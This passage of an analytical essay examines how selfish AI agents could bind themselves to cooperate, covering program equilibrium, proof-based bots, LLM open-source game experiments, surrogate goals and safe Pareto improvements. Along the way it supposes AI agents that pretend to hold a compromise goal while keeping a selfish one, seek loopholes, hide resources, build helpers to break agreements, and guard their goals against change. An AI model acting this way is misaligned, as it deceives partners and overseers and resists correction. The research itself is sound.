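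It is also unclear what the constraint consists of. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) found two readings in the book. The constraint could be a permanent mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate even though it would prefer to defect. Or it could be a new preference for cooperating with others who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the gain from defecting. MacIntosh favored the second reading, because an agent with the new preference cooperates voluntarily. But such an agent is doing what it now wants most, so it has changed its goals.

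That leaves the mechanism as the only real alternative to a change of goals, and MacIntosh showed why it must be permanent. Once B had cooperated, A would serve its selfish goal better by dropping the constraint and raiding, so B would trust only a constraint that A couldn't drop. MacIntosh concluded that a person with a permanent mechanism has rationally arranged to act irrationally, a puzzle much like Parfit's about dispositions. A machine's designer doesn't need to settle whether the act is rational, because A can hand the decision to a program it can't override and show B the program.

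### Programs that read each other

Game theorists call this arrangement a program game. Each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code as input, and the programs then choose the actions. The players remain selfish, because each picks the program that will bring it the highest payoff. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The term comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's work in 2004. The analysis assumes that the code each player shows is the code that runs.

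The simplest cooperative program compares texts. It cooperates if the other program is identical to it and raids otherwise. If A and B both submit this program, they get 3 units each. If B submits anything else, A's program raids, so B gets at most 1. The same holds for A, so neither has a reason to switch. The players cooperate even though they still want different things, whereas the two robots with the battery had identical programs and came into conflict.

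But a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself breaks easily. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist points out that one extra space would make two such programs defect against each other. So would writing one of them as "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if identical, cooperate, otherwise defect".

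Program equilibrium also doesn't determine how the players divide the gains. In Oesterheld's example, one player's program always cooperates and the other's cooperates only 60% of the time. If A is the player that sometimes raids, A averages 3.4 units and B averages 1.8. B still accepts, because any other program would get it at most 1. A could cooperate as little as a third of the time before B had nothing to gain. The machines therefore have to bargain over the programs, much as they would over the weights in a merger.

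In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of programs' texts with reasoning about their behavior. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

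Two FairBots might seem to get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. In fact they cooperate, for the following reason:

1. Let P be the statement that A's program cooperates with B's, and Q the statement that B's cooperates with A's.
2. By its code, A's program cooperates if there is a proof of Q, and B's cooperates if there is a proof of P.
3. So if there is a proof of "P and Q", then P and Q are both true.
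4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. The system can prove step 3, so it can prove "P and Q".
5. Each program finds the proof it was looking for and cooperates.

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor, but here it makes cooperation possible. The two programs can be written in different languages and even use different proof systems, within limits. But the outcome depends heavily on what they search for. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, examined the reverse design, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two such programs defect against each other. Against a version of FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs, the reverse design cooperates while FairBot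 defects. This result settled an open problem.

A selfish player could do better than FairBot, which cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone. Machine A could get 4 units by raiding such an opponent, but with FairBot it gets only 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but raids unconditional cooperators.

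An agent that changes its goals too readily can do worse than one that stays selfish. If A rewrote itself to pursue the equal-weight compromise goal, it would cooperate whatever B did, and a selfish B running PrudentBot would exploit it. If A instead kept its selfish goal and submitted PrudentBot, it would get 3 units from the same B.

Searching for proofs takes computing power. A FairBot that checks only proofs up to some maximum length still cooperates with itself if the maximum is large enough, but it may fail to recognize other programs that cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe an opponent that searches for a proof that it is facing one particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. To cooperate with this opponent, FairBot must prove that the opponent's search will fail, and that proof might be longer than FairBot's maximum. Whether it is longer is an open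 problem in logic.

Oesterheld's own approach uses simulation. A program that runs the other program and copies its choice never finishes if the other does the same, because each run starts another. Oesterheld therefore adds a small chance, say 5%, that the program cooperates without running anything. The rest of the time, it runs the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies that, and so on back to the start. Against a machine that always raids, this program still cooperates 5% of the time, so it averages 0.95 units instead of 1. The raider averages 1.15, but would have got 3 by submitting the same program.

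### How much must the programs see?

These results assume that each program can read all of the other, which real agents may not allow. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if A and B can always change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, and neither chooses its program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both machines raid. The result would apply if B could only test A's program on sample cases, because A could change how it behaves in every other case.

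Partial transparency may be enough if it reveals the right things. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight programs, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where a program receives no information about its opponent, to 1, where it is told exactly which program it faces. They also varied the programs' caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent that it would cooperate with under full transparency.

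At that level of caution, a transparency of 0.47 allowed only mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it when higher-earning programs became more common. Less cautious programs, which required a probability of only 0.5, needed a transparency of just 0.14 when the signals described the opponent's behavior and 0.07 when they described its code. Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds probably depend on which eight programs were included, but the pattern is relevant to A and B because a machine with more to lose from a mistake should be more cautious, so it will need its partner to be more transparent.

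### Language models in open-source games

FairBot's logic would be hard to apply to a large neural network, but language models can read and write ordinary programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They collected 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive strategy names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

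In the basic prisoner's dilemma, A would gain by cheating only if it could fool B more than two-thirds of the time, so accuracy like this would be more than enough to deter A. But nobody wrote these 239 programs to mislead a reader, and the author of the program B reads might want to mislead B.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the agents saw their opponent's program from the previous stage, then wrote their own for ten rounds of play. The researchers told some agents just to maximize their own payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

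The researchers also simulated what would happen if the more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game, where players collected colored coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking the wrong color, the plain payoff-maximizers took over.

This is only weak evidence for program equilibrium in practice. The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies that reward or punish the opponent's earlier moves. Such strategies can sustain cooperation without anyone reading code when the game is repeated, but A and B may get only one chance.

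*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested nine strategies, each a short document in plain English rather than code. Every strategy played itself and each of the others. In each round, one side, the divider, could split 60 units equally or keep them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the divider's strategy required. Glass valued v units at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit counted for less. The table shows the three highest scores and the two lowest.

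| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with this strategy | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share with everyone | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.43 |

The strategy called Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. An author who cared only about their own score would have done best by submitting Mirror. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of the 81 pairings, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78.

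The game's setup favored cooperation. A player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one away, while the ratio in A and B's prisoner's dilemma is 3 to 1. The model also carried out every strategy faithfully, so no player could submit one document and follow another. When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and refusing are both consistent with the rule. The models chose to share, but no theorem like Löb's guarantees that they always will.

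### Acting as if

Programs like these bind an agent in one kind of situation. A might be able to go further by always acting as though it had the compromise goal while privately keeping its own. Bostrom raised this possibility in a footnote about evidential decision theory, under which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that others like it had done the same. Bostrom remarked that it might get an equivalent result by choosing, at each moment, to act as if it had that goal.

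Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will make the same choice as A in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to A, and raiding is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, so A cooperates without changing its goals. But if A learns what B did before choosing, A's choice is no longer evidence about B's. Raiding now gets A one more unit whatever B did, so an agent that decides afresh at each moment will raid. An agent that had adopted the altruistic goal would still cooperate. To do the same without changing its goals, A has to bind itself to a policy before it learns what B did.

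Whether commitment is equivalent to a change of goals also depends on what B responds to. A reliable policy of acting as if A had the compromise goal is as good as having it if B cares only about what A will do, but not if B insists on seeing the goal itself.

Even a binding policy can differ from a real change of goals when something happens that nobody foresaw. Suppose A and B bind themselves never to raid each other's share of the supply, and then a new source of energy appears. An agent with the compromise goal would send the new energy wherever it best served that goal. An agent bound only by the rule would try to take all of it. Bostrom gives a similar warning about an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi and treats people well because doing so helps. Its behavior would change at once if it could calculate more digits by harming people.

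A could try to close every gap with a single rule, "always do what the compromise goal ranks highest", which would also cover the new energy. But A would have a reason to look for loopholes unless its selfish goal no longer influenced anything, in which case A would in effect have changed its goal.

Pretending to have the compromise goal would also take A ongoing computation and memory. Before each act, A would need to work out what the compromise goal requires and check that it is about to do that, while storing a selfish goal that never affects the result. An agent that acted as if it had the compromise goal in every situation, forever, might therefore delete its selfish goal to save memory, and so change its goals after all. It would have a reason to keep the selfish goal only if the binding might one day lapse, and B should worry about that possibility.

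A commitment can also fail to cover successors. Suppose A has bound its own actions but can still build other agents. It could build a helper that wants energy for machine A, and let the helper raid. Machine A would get 4 units, although A had kept its word. An agent with the equal-weight compromise goal would have no reason to do this, since the raid would reduce the total, and it would try to give its successors the same goal. A selfish agent wants its successors to have its goal too, but it has no such reason to pass on its promise unless keeping promises is one of its final goals.

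B must therefore insist that the binding cover everything A builds, including improved versions of A. If A and B cooperate only because their programs are exact copies, cooperation ends as soon as one of them upgrades its code. Programs that use proofs can keep cooperating after an upgrade, but a larger, more complicated successor may need longer proofs.

### How much of a merger's gain can commitment capture?

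In the earlier bargaining example, each machine got 49 of the 100 units from a merger and an average of 30 from war. Suppose they instead bind themselves with programs that take 4 units to write and check. If the programs cover every situation, each machine gets 48, nearly as much as in a merger.

Now suppose the programs fail to cover a tenth of the remaining energy. The machines fight over that tenth and destroy 40% of it, the same proportion as in the war. Each machine then gets about 46 units on average. Commitment still gives them about 85% of what they would have gained by merging instead of going to war.

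This gives a paperclip maker a reason to merge, since the 49 from merging is better than the 46 from commitment. A selfish agent also has to consider the chance, q, that what the merged agent does for it still counts under its old goal. If A values energy at its square root, the merger is worth 7q to it and the commitment about 6.8, so A should merge only if q is above about 0.97. An agent that identifies itself by its goals would set q at zero and prefer even an imperfect commitment over any merger.

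However, the average doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. Even a small gap in what the programs cover could leave B with nothing if it let A seize the whole supply permanently. B might then refuse to rely on a commitment, no matter how well it covers ordinary cases, and demand that A change its goals instead.

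## Would changing only some goals be enough?

If B won't rely on a commitment, A could still offer partial self-modification, a smaller change than a merger. A would change some of its final goals, or their weights, and keep the rest. In the simplest case, A still wants energy for itself but adds a limited concern for B, so that a unit of energy for B counts k times as much as a unit for A.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A's choice then depends on k:

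- If B cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3k to A and raiding is worth 4. Cooperating is at least as good if k is at least 1/3.
- If B raids, cooperating is worth 4k and raiding is worth 1 + k. Cooperating is again at least as good if k is at least 1/3.

If k is above 1/3, A leaves B's share alone whatever B does. A can therefore still value its own energy almost three times as much as B's, whereas an impartial agent would have a k of 1. As with a commitment, A doesn't have to decide whether a merged agent would be "me". Only the new part of its goal needs a fixed reference, "energy for machine B".

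How large k must be depends on the payoffs, and a k that is too small can cause a different conflict. Suppose a lone raider gets 5 units instead of 4. A now needs a k of at least 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator. If both machines have a k of 0.5, each would rather raid a cooperator (5 against 4.5) but give way to a raider (2.5 against 1.5). Each then wants to convince the other that it will raid no matter what.

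A smaller change also doesn't reduce what A can lose. If B stays selfish, it raids, and A gets 0, just as it would if A had become impartial. A can avoid this by making the new weight conditional, so that B's energy counts only while B gives A's energy a weight above 1/3. Against a selfish B, A is then selfish too, and both get 1. B has a selfish reason to make the same change, because it can then get 3. But if each machine waits for the other's weight to rise, both weights may stay at zero. Each should instead check the other's program for the conditional clause itself, much as programs do in a program equilibrium.

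### A final goal of keeping agreements

A could also care about keeping its own promises rather than about machine B. Bostrom suggested that an agent might make honoring its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had this goal. A would remain selfish about everything its agreements didn't cover.

A now wants the agreement kept, which can close the earlier loophole where A builds a helper to raid. But the goal must cover what A's helpers do, since an agent that only wants to avoid breaking promises itself could still have a helper do the raiding.

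The new goal must outweigh whatever A could gain by cheating. Let L be the loss that A's new goal assigns to a broken agreement, measured in units of energy. In the prisoner's dilemma, raiding a cooperator gains A one unit, so L must be above 1. If A and B have instead agreed to split 98 units equally and A could seize them all, L must be above 49.

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) discussed a similar comparison for an AI dealing with humans. The AI's likelihood of attacking depends on how much it expects to get from cooperation compared with an attack that might fail. Shulman suggested building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, which would help here too. If machine A had no use for more than 50 units, seizing all 98 would gain it only one more useful unit, and a small L would be enough.

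The selfish part of A's goal will still lead it to read every agreement narrowly. If L is 10, A will take an extra unit whenever it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that this breaks the agreement. A larger L makes A more careful, but A may then waste energy guarding against trivial breaches, or refuse to sign anything. Rewarding A for each promise it keeps would be worse, because A could collect rewards by making millions of easy promises.

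B could also exploit the goal by threatening A until A signed a bad agreement. A would carry out the agreement even after the threat had passed. A could exclude agreements made under threat, but it would need a reliable way to tell a threat from hard bargaining.

### A surrogate goal

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an essay for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Tobias Baumann proposed a partial change of goals to deflect threats. The agent adds a surrogate goal, a concern for something it had no reason to care about, so that others threaten that instead of what it originally valued. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money and survival, and she adds a strong desire to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob, who might have threatened to kill her, now threatens to make the sphere. If she refuses to pay and he carries out his threat,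 she is still alive.

Suppose B demands 2 units from A and threatens to spend 1 unit burning out a battery that holds 10. If A gives in 80% of the time, B expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4 units, and A expects to lose 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 units. Now suppose A dislikes the sphere exactly as much as losing the battery, and making the sphere also takes 1 unit. B can threaten to make the sphere instead and still expects to gain 1.4 units, but A expects to lose only 1.6 units, because B no longer destroys anything when A refuses.

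A keeps its whole selfish goal, and the added goal rarely affects what it does, since nobody makes such spheres by accident. But the change doesn't stop B from extracting energy or make either machine cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. It helps only when someone carries out a threat. Such threats could matter before a merger, because each side can improve its terms by threatening to destroy the supply.

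Baumann argued that the surrogate goal should leave threats about as attractive as before. If it made them less attractive, a threatener might punish the agent for adopting it, and would aim the punishment at the original goal. But if it made them more attractive, the agent would lose more resources to extortion. This balance is hard to find when the threatener knows something the agent doesn't. Baumann (2019) modeled this problem mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

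For example, suppose B knows that platinum is scarce and that the sphere would take 1.5 units of it. Threatening to make the sphere is now worth only 1.3 to B, so B threatens the battery instead. A could get B to threaten the sphere again by giving in to sphere threats 83% of the time, which would raise their value to B slightly above 1.4. But A would have to guess how often to give in, because it doesn't know how much platinum the sphere would take.

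Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a second difficulty. A good surrogate goal doesn't change the agent's ordinary behavior, so others see little evidence that the agent has it. B will often see A protect its batteries but may never see it do anything about platinum. A could spend energy hunting for spheres to prove that it cares about them, or it could let B read its goal directly, if B can.

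A harder problem is whether A would keep the surrogate. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Caspar Oesterheld with proposing the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and notes that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar but rejected it because the changed agent would want to change again. The surrogate cuts A's expected loss from 3.6 units to 1.6 when measured by its old goal, but the loss is still 3.6 by its new goal, because the sphere is now as bad as losing the battery. A therefore has as much reason to protect itself against sphere threats as it once had to protect its batteries, and could do so by adding another surrogate or deleting the first. Baumann suggests making the agent value keeping its changed utility function for its own sake, though this might also block later changes that it had good reason to make.

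### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. They wrote 101 scenarios with help from OpenAI's GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

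Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, and a three-step method came close. In that method, the model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as the ordinary threat it replaces, and answers the rewritten message in a fresh session. Because the model doesn't see the surrogate threat when it answers, it can't give in less often on the grounds that no harm would follow.

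The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone might burn money for reasons unrelated to threats. The models' choices should have stayed the same in these scenarios, but they changed by about 9 percentage points with fine-tuning and by roughly 1 to 5 with the three-step method. The three-step method avoided most of the unwanted change because it hardly alters the model. It is closer to a policy of acting as if the model had the goal, so someone who inspected only the model's own preferences wouldn't find a concern about burning money.

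These were old models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and they could only give in or refuse. Real targets have other options, such as answering the rumors with advertising, and it isn't always clear what the equivalent response to a surrogate threat would be. Oesterheld and colleagues also didn't test whether a threatener would believe that a model had the new goal.

### Improving every outcome

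Oesterheld and Conitzer generalized surrogate goals in 2022 with the concept of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, and at least one better off in some outcome, whatever they would otherwise have done. Replacing the battery with the sphere qualifies because a refused threat no longer burns out A's battery, B spends the same amount, and nothing else changes.

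The argument assumes that players never choose an action if some alternative would do better whatever the other players do, and that they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. The players don't have to agree on how the original game would have ended. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the reasoning to anyone who must choose which game other people will play, such as a friend of both players.

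In the original proposal, people send representatives to play for them and may jointly agree to give those representatives different utility functions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, objected that outsiders would need detailed knowledge of how a representative makes decisions to know which utility function it was using. They looked for improvements that selfish players could reach by making promises anyone can check afterward.

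In one example, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each country controls the waters nearest to it, and both claim the middle. If one sends its navy to the middle and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control of the middle and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they fight a war that is terrible for both. If each country expects to get the 5, no settlement will satisfy both, because only one of them can get it.

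The two countries can still agree to a "token game" without changing what either one wants. Each writes down the move it would have made, and they reveal their papers together. They then carry out a lottery over real outcomes, chosen beforehand so that a country that would have got v gets 0.6v + 2 on average. The winner still gets 5, the loser gets 2 instead of 0, joint control is worth 3.2 instead of 2, and war is less bad.

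Such promises may be possible more often than useful changes of goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 50,000 two-player games with random payoffs for each size from three to nine actions per player. Giving representatives new utility functions could produce a safe Pareto improvement in 6.4% of the games. Token games could produce one in 9.0% of the games, or in 46% if the players could also pay each other.

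But in most of the games where token games with payments helped, only one player could gain. When new utility functions helped, both players could gain, and in about 97% of those games they preferred the same improvement. Changing goals worked less often, but the players had less to disagree about. The games had random payoffs, so they are a poor guide to how often either method would be possible in real disputes.

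### A compromise goal for the contested supply

A and B could also adopt a compromise goal for only the energy they fight over and remain selfish about everything else. Suppose each machine has 30 units that the other can't reach, and they fight over another 40. If the compromise goal gives A's and B's goals equal weight, each might get 20 of the contested units and have 50 in total. A wouldn't have to give up its own 30 units, even if B could do more with them.

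The machines would then have a reason to fight over what counts as contested. If A could get 10 of B's private units reclassified as contested, the contested supply would grow to 50, and A would end up with 55 units and B with 45. A would come out ahead as long as it used fewer than 5 units to win that argument. In the seaway dispute, if only one country claims the other's waters, it provokes international outrage and does worse than if it had claimed only the middle. A and B may have no outsiders to punish such claims.

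Energy can also move between the private and contested categories. Suppose A's new goal counts each private unit as 1 and each contested unit as ½, whichever machine gets it. If A can move contested energy into its private batteries, where it counts as private, A will move it even if almost half leaks away. The agreement should therefore classify energy by its source rather than its location.

The machines might prefer to take private energy into account, so that the contested supply goes where it is needed most. Suppose A has 50 private units and B has 10. Under a compromise goal of equalizing their totals, B would get all 40 contested units. But if A hid 20 of its private units, it would get 10 of the contested units and really have 60 in total. The shared part of A's goal can't prevent this if the selfish part controls what A reveals.

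Two agents can fully share one goal and still neglect it in favor of their selfish goals. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagined two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both spend their money on the climate, each gets 40,000 units. But either fund can then get 50,000 by switching to its local streets, so both switch and each gets only 30,000. Without a contract, both would stay with the climate only if each valued the other's satisfaction at least half as much as its own.

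The funds' shared goal fails because each fund can spend its money on a private goal instead. A and B's compromise would therefore have to cover any equipment or computing time that either machine could divert from the shared supply to itself. The more of these resources it covers, the closer the machines come to a full merger.

A little remaining selfishness can do as much damage as a lot, as in the earlier game where two suppliers kept undercutting each other's quality. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, each agent scores 9 when both supply a quality of 7, and 2 when both supply a quality of 0. If only one agent drops from 7 to 6, it scores 10 and the other scores 6.

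Suppose each agent also values the other's score at k times its own. Staying at 7 is then worth 9 + 9k and dropping to 6 is worth 10 + 6k, so a k of 1/3 is enough to keep both at 7. But if both start at 0, an agent that raised its quality alone would score 0 while the other scored 4. That is worth 4k to the agent, which is less than the 2 + 2k it gets by staying at 0 unless k reaches 1. Partly selfish agents with a k between 1/3 and 1 can therefore sustain the best outcome, but they can also get stuck in the worst one.

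### What would B settle for?

For each change, the table shows how A would act in three situations. In the second, A finds a new source of energy that neither machine had foreseen. In the third, A refuses a demand and B carries out its threat.

| Change to A's goal | Prisoner's dilemma | New source of energy | Refused threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight just above 1/3 on B's energy | Cooperates | Takes it, unless B would gain about three times as much | Loses energy |
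| Keeping agreements | Cooperates if it has agreed to | Takes it, unless an agreement covers it | Loses energy |
| Surrogate goal | Raids | Takes it | Loses nothing it originally valued |
| Compromise over the supply | Cooperates | Shares it only if it counts as part of the supply | Loses energy |

A could combine these changes, for example by adopting both a surrogate goal and a goal of keeping agreements. This would leave A selfish wherever it had promised nothing, and would protect its batteries while it negotiated. B might accept this if its main concern was raids on the existing supply. If B was worried about situations that no agreement could anticipate, it would ask A to give some weight to B's energy, probably more than 1/3.

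Both machines might want the larger weight. Suppose each will have 100 chances to give up a unit so that the other can gain, and the possible gains are spread evenly between 0 and 4 units. A machine with a k of 1/3 gives only when the other would gain more than 3. If both have that weight, each gives up 25 units and receives 87.5, for a net gain of 62.5. If both are impartial, each gives up 75 and receives 187.5, for a net gain of 112.5. If they stopped at the smallest weight that prevents raids, they would miss almost half of what they could gain.

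That calculation changes if one machine will have most of the chances to give. If A expects 100 chances and B expects 10, A loses about 16 units when both have a k of 1/3 and about 56 when both are impartial. B would still want the larger change, but A would refuse it unless it got something in return. In another AXRP interview, Oesterheld observed that more ways of reaching good outcomes often mean more outcomes to choose between, which usually makes the choice harder. A partial change has this disadvantage compared with an all-or-nothing offer, because A and B can bargain over every weight and boundary.

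A partial change might also be an option for an agent A that identifies itself by its final goals and so regards a merger as its own death. If A thinks of survival as a matter of degree, it could accept a k of 1/3, which leaves three-quarters of the total weight on its own energy. But other partners may ask for the same concession. After nine such concessions, only a quarter of the weight would be on A's own energy, and A would give up a unit to provide each of the nine partners with 0.4. No single concession would have reduced A's share by more than a quarter of its previous value. An agent that wanted to stay mostly selfish would need to set a limit before the first deal, for example with a clause that protected its original goal.
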